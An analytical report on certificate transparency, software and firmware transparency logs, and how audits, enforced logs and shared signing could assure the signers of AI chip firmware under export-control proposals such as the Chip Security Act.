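Treitz and Künnemann used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to find out what the evidence can show about who is to blame when a browser accepts a false certificate. They wanted a method that would identify everyone responsible without blaming anyone innocent. They compared ordinary Certificate Transparency with two additions to it.

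| Arrangement | Who must be honest | Whom the evidence can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Certificate Transparency | The logs and the monitor | The authority |
| SCT auditing: browsers send certificates and timestamps to a monitor | The monitor | The authority and the logs, for the certificates sent |
| Gossip: browsers send tree heads to a monitor | The monitor | The logs; the authority only if the logs are honest |

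In the ordinary system, an authority can sign a false certificate and a colluding log can hide it, leaving an honest monitor with no evidence against either. Gossip reveals that a log is showing different trees to different parties, but a tree head does not contain the authority's signature, so it cannot show who signed the false certificate or whether there was one.

SCT auditing closes this gap because the monitor receives the certificate itself. Chrome does this for users who have opted in, but it sends Google only a random selection of the certificates they receive. If Chrome sends each certificate with probability *p*, and the attacker shows these users a false one *n* times, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for an auditor's sample. If *p* were one in 10,000, auditing would be practically certain to detect an attack as large as the DigiNotar one, whose victims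 used almost 300,000 internet addresses. It would have a 0.01% chance of detecting an attack on one person who visits the site once.

Public logging also depends on a small group of log operators. An attacker needs the help of any two, so all but one of the seven or eight must be honest. Treitz and Künnemann add that Google in effect chooses the group for every browser, since website owners have no reason to use a log that Chrome does not accept. Logging is still a clear improvement on a system in which any one of hundreds of authorities could secretly sign for any site, because an attacker now has to control an authority's key and also find two log operators willing to hide the certificate.

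In the formal model, an attacker corrupts an authority by obtaining its key, so blaming an authority means only showing that its key made the signature. The evidence cannot show whether the authority was dishonest, had its key stolen, or was following a government's orders.

### Fina: eighteen months in the public logs

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. The internet company Cloudflare uses this address for a service that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Someone with one of these certificates and its private key could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina and whose traffic they could intercept.

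Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the times at which Fina issued and revoked each of the twelve certificates. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes of issuing them, but the other seven remained valid for between nine days and more than three months. Fina said it had entered the addresses incorrectly while testing its systems, but one such error is unlikely to explain twelve certificates over 18 months. On 6 November 2024 Fina revoked three of them within five minutes of one another, so someone there was at least handling these certificates ten months before the problem became public.

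The first public sign in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the technology forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare's program for security researchers received two reports, but staff misjudged both. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) told Mozilla's mailing list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare began investigating that day, after another mailing list message reached the right team, and Fina revoked the last certificates the next morning.

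Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice, since it runs a log and a monitor that alerts customers to false certificates. But the monitor did not send alerts for certificates that named an IP address. It also lacked good filters, and Cloudflare has too many certificates for its staff to review every alert by hand, so the company had not turned on alerts for all its own domains.

Once Cloudflare did look at the logs, it had a first list of nine certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, and it could check that nobody had issued others for its names. Nobody could compile such a list for DigiNotar, even after months of forensic work.

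Cloudflare still called the discovery lucky. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's software did. Most of the programs that make encrypted connections to services like 1.1.1.1 do not require logging, so those that trusted Fina would have accepted its certificates even if Fina had never logged them. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but it would probably not have seen an interception between a user and Cloudflare's network. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

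### eMudhra: no entries, and only browsers protected

The logging requirement protected users from eMudhra's guessable keys without any help from monitors. The logs contain no website certificates from the weak intermediates, so nobody can have used a forged one against Firefox, Chrome, Edge or Safari unless at least two log operators were hiding entries.

The empty logs don't rule out attacks on software that accepts unlogged certificates. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists more than 20 packages that needed updates, including curl, a download tool, and Electron, a framework for building desktop applications.

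For software that does not require logging, a log shows only what the signer, or a thief with the signer's key, chose to submit. This limit matters even more for firmware, where the receiving device controls whether a signed file runs.

### Logs for software and firmware

A valid signature on a program shows whose key signed it but not what else that key has signed. Someone who stole the key, or a dishonest employee, could sign a special version for one victim, and the victim's device would accept it. Several companies now record the software they release in public logs, so a special version must either be visible to everyone or be missing from the log.

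*Rekor v2 GA* describes the current version of the log run by Sigstore, a signing service widely used for open-source software. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* covers the system software on its phones, and *Evolving Verifiable Trust* extends the idea to its Android apps. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that process AI requests from Apple devices. Microsoft runs a log for some of its Azure cloud services.

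| Log | What it records | Who checks | What happens to unlogged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | Signatures on software, and signed statements about it | Users who run a Sigstore tool | The tool rejects it |
| Google Pixel | The name of each system image and a hash of its verification data, from the Pixel 6 onwards | The phone's owner, from a computer | The check fails, but Google does not describe the phone refusing to start |
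| Google apps and Android system modules | Production releases after 1 May 2026 | Anyone, with Google's tools | The check fails, but Google does not describe the device blocking it |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Hashes of all code that runs on the servers | The user's device, automatically | The device will not send the server any data |
| Microsoft Signing Transparency | Signed statements with hashes and build details | Customers and auditors | They can detect the missing entry |

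Sigstore's log returns an inclusion proof as soon as a developer uploads a signature. The developer keeps the proof with the software, so a user can check it later without contacting the log. Sigstore turned on witnessing in November 2025, about a month after it released the new version.

A public log is of little use for monitoring if nobody can read it fast enough. NVIDIA signs a software tool called AICR through Sigstore and wanted to watch for signatures that used its identity but did not come from its releases. The old log did not support searches for that kind of identity, so NVIDIA would have had to read every entry. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that the scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. The new log supplies entries in batches of 256, which makes scanning about 100 times faster, and one process can now keep up.

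Google designed the Pixel log to address the risk of a stolen signing key. Publishing to the log is a separate process from signing, so a thief who has only the signing key cannot add an entry. But the phone's owner has to check whether its system image is in the log. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* tells owners to connect the phone to a computer, copy two values from it and run a program that prints "OK" or "FAILURE". Few owners are likely to do this. In the simplest version of the check, the phone reports its own values, so malicious system software might report those of a genuine image. Google offers a more thorough procedure for people who want more confidence.

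The 2026 extension to Google's apps has the same weakness. A researcher can use it to prove that a signed app was never an official release, which a signature alone could not do, but must first obtain a copy of the app. Google is also working to include other companies' apps, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*.

A firmware demonstration by Google aims to prevent devices from installing or starting an update unless it is in a public log, where security researchers can find and analyse it. A device could enforce this much as a browser enforces Certificate Transparency, by requiring the log's proof along with the signature.

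Microsoft lists firmware as a possible use for its log, but the log currently covers only four cloud services, one of which is the log itself. A typical entry can include the source code version, build details and hashes of the finished files. Microsoft also requires a version number that only increases, so that customers can reject an old version with known flaws. The company presents the log as a way to detect misuse of a signing key and does not claim that the log prevents such misuse.

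Apple's system comes closest to what browsers do. Each server's hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which software the server has started. The user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested software matches a log entry can read it. Someone with Apple's signing key might start unlogged software on a server, but users' devices would not send that server anything. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. Until then, outsiders can see that a release exists but cannot examine what it does.

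In June 2026 Apple extended this system to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA's AI chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts every component, from firmware to applications, as subject to its transparency guarantees, which brings the system close to being a log of AI chip firmware. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the software Apple and Google built to host the system is open source, so others can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer and did not say whether the log already included the firmware of NVIDIA's chips.

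Apple also uses periodic audits. *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes Ernst & Young's examination of the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute servers for service, covering May 2025 to April 2026. Before Apple certifies a server's keys, several teams inspect the hardware and a third party observes the process. The software log cannot show whether they did this properly, because a server with tampered hardware could still run software that is in the log.

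## Whether periodic audits can assure a firmware signer for AI chips

Firmware is the low-level code that controls a chip's components. An AI chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its designer has signed, much as a browser accepts only certificates from authorities it trusts. Several proposals would use firmware to enforce rules about where AI chips operate and how people use them. The firmware signer, who holds the signing key, could remove a rule by signing a version without it. A yearly audit might reassure people who depend on the rule, but it would have to catch misuse of the signing key, and auditors of certificate authorities have rarely been the first to find such misuse.

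### Rules that rest on signed firmware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the most ambitious plan. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", whose firmware could enforce rules such as a limit on the computing used to train a model or on the region where the chip works. Rival states could then prove to each other that they were keeping an agreement without revealing what they were computing.

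Other proposals need fewer changes to the hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests firmware updates that make a chip report its location and require regular authorisation to keep running. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, says regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks would let honest owners show cheaply that they still have their chips.

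*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it critical that owners cannot go back to old firmware if the rules change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses older firmware. This restrains the owner but not the signer, who can put any version number on an altered image.

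*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that preventing a chip designer from abusing its usual authority to sign updates would require a secure way to revoke the designer's key. Carmakers have a similar problem. According to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), an attacker with a stolen signing key could put malicious but validly signed firmware on a whole fleet.

### The Chip Security Act

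In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to show where their AI chips are. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, had earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up, but the act is milder. The March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reveal whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. The audits among these options are visits to the chip's buyer, not to the company that signs the firmware.

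The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the act's urgency to an indictment a week earlier, which alleged that a server company's co-founder had diverted NVIDIA processors to China. By July the act was heading for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The chip measures were still under negotiation on 3 December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee first signalled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

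Supporters most often discuss a ping, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate.

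The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

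*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges pings feasible at a "non-trivial cost" but with significant shortcomings. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The third party would still depend on the firmware signer, because altered firmware might, for example, give the chip's secret key to a computer near the server, which would then answer in the chip's place.

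### What NVIDIA discloses about signing

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips contain a small security processor that starts first, from memory that nobody can alter. According to the Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, this processor checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it. That firmware then checks and loads the main control program. On its BlueField data processors, NVIDIA stores a hash of its public key in fuses on the chip so the chip can recognise the right key. A buyer who loses confidence in NVIDIA cannot simply appoint another signer.

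Some settings can change without new firmware, including the mode that protects customers' data and the configuration of the links between chips. If a designer implemented a rule as one of these settings, someone with access might switch it off without creating a new firmware signature that could be audited or logged.

NVIDIA also offers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that customers can install. On Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, it checks daily or on demand whether anyone has tampered with the firmware. The chip signs measurements of its own state, and an NVIDIA service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware. This should detect tampering by a customer or an intruder, but it offers little protection against NVIDIA itself, which signs the firmware, supplies the reference values and runs the comparison.

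In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA rejects remote kill switches because they create a single point of failure, and calls for "independent validation" of security. The signing key is also a single point of failure, so the same argument supports an outside check on how NVIDIA uses it.

NVIDIA's H100 chip has passed an outside check against FIPS 140-3, an American government standard for cryptographic equipment. It passed at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, a consultancy that worked on the validation. The certificate is for the product and doesn't cover who at NVIDIA can sign firmware.

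### Reviewing the code: the S.A.F.E. program

According to Microsoft, cloud companies used to commission their own audits of suppliers' firmware, and usually only the company that commissioned an audit benefited from its assurance. Microsoft and Google therefore helped the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data centre hardware, set up a shared program. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., requires a review of every production version of a device's firmware.

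The device's maker chooses an approved reviewer and gives it the source code and design documents. The reviewer looks for flaws in the code, including ways to bypass the signature check. A wider review also covers the boundaries between components, and the widest covers physical attacks. The maker fixes the problems and the reviewer checks the fixes. For later versions, the reviewer focuses on the changes.

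The reviewer then writes a detailed confidential report and, if the maker wants it, a short public one. The short report, which the reviewer signs, lists the remaining vulnerabilities and identifies the firmware by its hash. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that nobody passes or fails. The maker decides whether to publish the short report, but cannot claim the program's endorsement unless it does. A reviewer who did not get enough information can refuse to write the short report.

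S.A.F.E. has the same weakness as WebTrust, in that the company under review selects the reviewer, but it vets reviewers better. A technical committee judges them mainly on sample reports, puts newcomers on probation for a year, and can suspend a reviewer who endorses firmware with passwords built into the code. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added a companion standard, S.O.L.I.D., with specific security requirements for each type of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

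The program examines code that a maker submits. It does not cover the room where the maker keeps its signing key, or a search for other images signed with that key. WebTrust auditors examine how a certificate authority keeps its keys, but they do not read its firmware. A signer of chip firmware would need both kinds of examination.

### How a chip signer differs from a web authority

| | Website certificate authority | AI chip firmware signer |
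|---|---|---|
| Signers | Many, most of them able to sign for any site | Usually one for each chip, its designer |
| Signatures | Millions a year at a large authority | Probably tens or hundreds of releases a year |
| Reach of one signature | The domains in one certificate, until it expires | Potentially every chip of a model, until the chips refuse that version |
| Contents | Readable fields | Machine code that takes an expert to analyse |
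| Who can recognise a false one | The domain's owner | Often only the signer |
| Who holds the checking device | A user who wants the check to work | An owner who may want it to fail |
| Connection | Online whenever it matters | Possibly offline for months |
| Alternative supplier | Another authority | None for a chip already in use |
| Governments | A few run authorities | The signer's own may give it orders, and others may distrust it for that reason |

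The auditor's work is easier because there are few signatures, so a team could study every firmware release carefully, which nobody can do for website certificates. Having a single signer also helps, because an outsider has only one organisation to watch.

Most of the other differences make the problem harder. A false certificate for one bank endangers that bank's customers, whereas one bad firmware image could let thousands of chips evade a rule. Victims and browser makers exposed many of the false certificates, and they had good reason to report them. The owner of a smuggled chip would welcome a bad firmware image and has no reason to report it.

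Owners can also attack the signature check physically, and no assurance about the signer helps against such attacks. Briefly disturbing an unprotected chip's voltage at the right moment can make it accept unsigned firmware. Kondziela and colleagues, who review firmware for the security company NCC Group, tried to bypass a device's check by injecting faults and soon found such attacks plausible.

### Sixty releases and one more

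Suppose a chip designer releases firmware 60 times a year. In January someone with access to the key signs an extra image that switches off the location check, and keeps it out of the records. At the end of the year the auditor asks for the release records and examines all 60. Each release has an approved request and a hash that matches the published file, so the auditor gives an unqualified opinion. The opinion is correct about those 60 releases, but the audit misses the extra image because the records don't include it.

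Auditors of web certificate authorities were unlikely to find rare faults because they checked small samples. Here the auditor has checked every record but still cannot find the extra firmware image, because the records don't include it.

Counting signatures would be a better test. If the hardware module that holds the key kept a tally that nobody could reset, a tally of 61 against records for 60 would reveal an unrecorded signature. Real counts would be larger and harder to reconcile, because an AI chip has several components with their own firmware and staff would also sign test versions. Sixty releases with ten signed parts each would produce 600 signatures, not counting tests. Software could match each signature to its purpose and show the auditor any it couldn't match.

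The tally covers only one module, though, so it leaves out any signatures made with a copy of the key on another device. A key can easily leave its module, as happened when a script exposed some of eMudhra's keys in an ordinary computer's memory.

Even an audit that found the extra signature could find it too late. On the yearly schedule that web authorities follow, the report on an image signed in early January could arrive 15 months later. If the extra signature is equally likely to be made on any day of the year, the average delay is nine months. Quarterly audits with a one-month reporting deadline would reduce the average to two and a half months and the maximum to four. A smuggler could still install the image on a warehouse full of chips in far less time.

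If the chips refuse any image without proof that it is in a public log, the signer must disclose the extra image, or at least its hash, before any chip will run it. Monitors could compare the log with the designer's published list of releases and notice the extra entry within about a day. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which is already public, could serve as a starting point for such a list. It shows which firmware versions work together in NVIDIA's secure modes and which versions customers cannot downgrade from.

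A dishonest designer could announce the image as its 61st release and describe it as a minor repair, and the entry would match the list. The log would preserve the date and the exact file as useful evidence for later, but someone would have to read the code to learn that the location check no longer worked.

### What auditors can check and a log cannot

A log records a key's use but not how its owner protects it. If an engineer copied the key last year and has not yet used the copy, the copy will not appear in any log. An auditor on site can count the copies, check who can open each safe, test whether one person could sign alone, and find out whether former employees still have access. Auditors found such weaknesses at Symantec and Certsuperior that no outsider could have seen.

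Key ceremonies matter even more for chips than for websites. Browser makers blocked eMudhra's guessable keys within days. But if a designer burned the hash of such a key into a chip's fuses and provided no way to replace the key, anyone who worked out the private key could sign firmware for that chip for the rest of its life. An auditor should therefore test the new key for known weaknesses and check that its hash matches the value to be burned into the fuses before the factory starts production.

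Losing the signing key could be nearly as bad as having it stolen. If a fire destroyed the only copies, the designer might be unable to fix a security flaw in any chip it had sold. Each backup reduces this danger but gives a thief another target. Auditors can examine this trade-off and watch staff restore the key from a backup, a test that no public log can replace.

Some of these visits should be unannounced. Rehman, who has no legal background, criticises the "periodic" inspections in the Chip Security Act because a buyer who knows the date can move incriminating items off the site. A dishonest signer could remove a spare hardware module in the same way. The Dutch government's inquiry made a similar complaint about the audits of DigiNotar.

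An insider may be the only witness to an unrecorded signature. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report export control violations. It passed the Senate in May 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), but still needed the House's approval at that point. An engineer who saw a colleague sign firmware for smugglers might well qualify for a reward, and could report it long before the next audit.

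### Making chips insist on the log

The log offers no protection unless the chip refuses to run firmware that isn't logged. If this check is in ordinary firmware, the signer can sign a version without it. Someone with physical access could then write that version into the chip's storage, and the boot code would accept it because the signature is valid. The check therefore belongs in the permanent boot code, along with a way to recognise the log's key.

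Hopper and Blackwell chips already have their permanent code, so NVIDIA could do this only in future designs. It could go in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, according to IOActive (2026), a security company that reviews firmware under S.A.F.E. Outsiders could read the design and confirm that it required the log, but they would still have to establish that the factory built the chip to that design.

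An offline chip can check the log as well, because the designer can attach the proof to the firmware. For a log with 600 entries, the proof needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes, plus the signatures of the log and its witnesses. The harder problem is that an offline chip can keep running old firmware without anyone outside knowing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests having chips prove at random times which firmware they are running, and confirming with sensors such as electricity meters that they have run continuously. An owner who has agreed to inspections might accept these checks, but a smuggler would not.

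A customer or regulator could check a chip already in use by comparing its signed measurements with the log, as Apple's devices do before they send data to a server. This works for cloud services whose customers can refuse to use an unverified chip, but not when a chip's owner and users all prefer the altered firmware.

### Who reads the code, and who else must sign

Source review can show what changed in each firmware release, which a log leaves open. After reading the changes, the reviewer must confirm that the signed file came from the reviewed code. A reproducible build makes this possible because the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. The reviewer builds the firmware independently and compares its hash with the one in the log.

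S.A.F.E. already supplies much of this, since its short reports are public, signed and tied to a hash. Large customers could refuse firmware without such a report. A stricter design would make the chip require the reviewer's signature as well as the designer's. At 60 releases a year, the reviewer would have about six days for each, so this is practical only if most releases change little. Urgent repairs could go out before the review, but a dishonest signer would then label its image urgent.

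The designer could also divide the power to sign among several organisations. Suppose a release needs approval from any three of five key holders, and each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that an attacker controls at least three holders is about 0.1%. The risks are probably not independent if all five holders are in one country or use the same equipment. Any three holders could also block a release by refusing to sign, which might delay an important fix.

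Resident inspectors are another option. With 60 releases a year, one inspector could attend every signing session, compare the hash with the reviewer's and check that it went into the log. But the inspector would not see someone sign firmware elsewhere with a copied key. Making the inspector one of the required key holders is safer, because a thief who copied the designer's key would still need the inspector's key to sign.

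Yearly audits, source review, an enforced log and more than one key holder together seem the best available design. If only one of these can be added to the audits, it should be the enforced log, because only the log exposes a secret signature no matter who made it. The log should not replace the audits, though, because several key holders who guard their keys carelessly are little better than one.

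### Trade secrets and unpatched flaws

A log needs only hashes of the firmware, and reviewers can read the source code under a confidentiality agreement, as they do in S.A.F.E. This addresses chip designers, who will object that firmware reveals how their products work. Outsiders then have to trust the reviewer's judgement about what the code does. Having two reviewers from different countries examine the same release can make that less risky, though the designer may reasonably hesitate to show its code to a firm that a rival government could pressure.

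Security flaws raise a harder objection. When a designer publishes repaired firmware, attackers can compare it with the old version to discover what the repair fixed, even without source code. Working only from the finished image, NVIDIA researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in another kind of data centre firmware, which manages servers remotely, and developed nine working attacks.

A log of hashes reveals far less, since it shows only that a new version exists. The designer could publish the file after customers had time to install it. S.A.F.E. allows a similar delay, typically up to 90 days, during which the maker can withhold an unrepaired flaw or the whole report. If firmware files were held back that long, independent researchers could not examine a malicious image for three months. Giving the file to the reviewers immediately would close most of that gap. Secrecy also protects designers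 less than they may suppose, because recipients of an update can often extract the file from it.

### Signing under orders

Governments appear on both sides of this problem. The US government wants export controls to work and fears that a company or its employees will sign an exemption. An American auditor working to American standards might give the government reasonable assurance about the company's procedures.

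A foreign government has the opposite fear, that Washington will order the company to sign something. At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its H20 chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). NVIDIA denies that its chips contain kill switches. An audit that NVIDIA paid for would be unlikely to persuade Beijing, and an audit of past signatures cannot rule out a future order.

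The Center for AI Safety answers this fear by saying that a clause in the Chip Security Act prohibits such vulnerabilities. But the words it quotes provide only that the act may not be construed as requiring a mechanism such as a kill switch, which leaves open whether another law could require one. Whatever the act provides, the designer could later use its signing key to authorise firmware with such a function.

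A government order to sign firmware can pass correctly through every internal control, as it can at state-run web authorities. An enforced log would at least make the resulting image visible. Requiring signatures from key holders in rival countries could do more, because no single government could compel enough of them to sign. But this would also give a foreign government some power over repairs to American chips, so the United States would probably accept it only as part of a treaty. Under ordinary export controls, other countries would have only the log and whatever their own experts found in the firmware.

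### No credible threat of distrust

Audits put pressure on certificate authorities because browser makers can act on the findings. Browser makers stopped trusting Symantec and Entrust, and the two companies' customers moved to other authorities. A data centre operator can buy its next chips from another supplier, but it cannot switch the chips it already owns to another firmware signer.

Rejecting the designer's future signatures would leave the chips it has already sold on their current firmware, with any flaws discovered later. The owners would suffer most, while the designer would already have been paid. The Dutch government faced a similar difficulty with DigiNotar, but certificates took only weeks to replace. Replacing a data centre's chips would cost far more and could take years.

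Regulators could also fine the signer or refuse it export licences, and large cloud companies could make future orders depend on clean audits and S.A.F.E. reports. These threats are most credible against a small designer with competitors. If a government and its largest companies depend on one designer's chips, they may be lenient, much as browser makers gave Symantec more time than Camerfirma.

A designer could strengthen the threat by providing for a successor signer. Each chip would leave the factory with the hashes of two keys, the designer's and one that an independent body kept in reserve. If the designer seriously abused its position, the body could disable the first key and sign future repairs itself. It would need the source code in escrow and engineers who understood it, and its key would be another target for thieves. NVIDIA might also see the power to disable its key as the kind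 of single-point control it opposes. That objection is fair unless several parties have to agree before anyone can use the power. Without some successor, chips already in use would still depend on the original signer for every repair, even after an auditor issued an adverse opinion on it.
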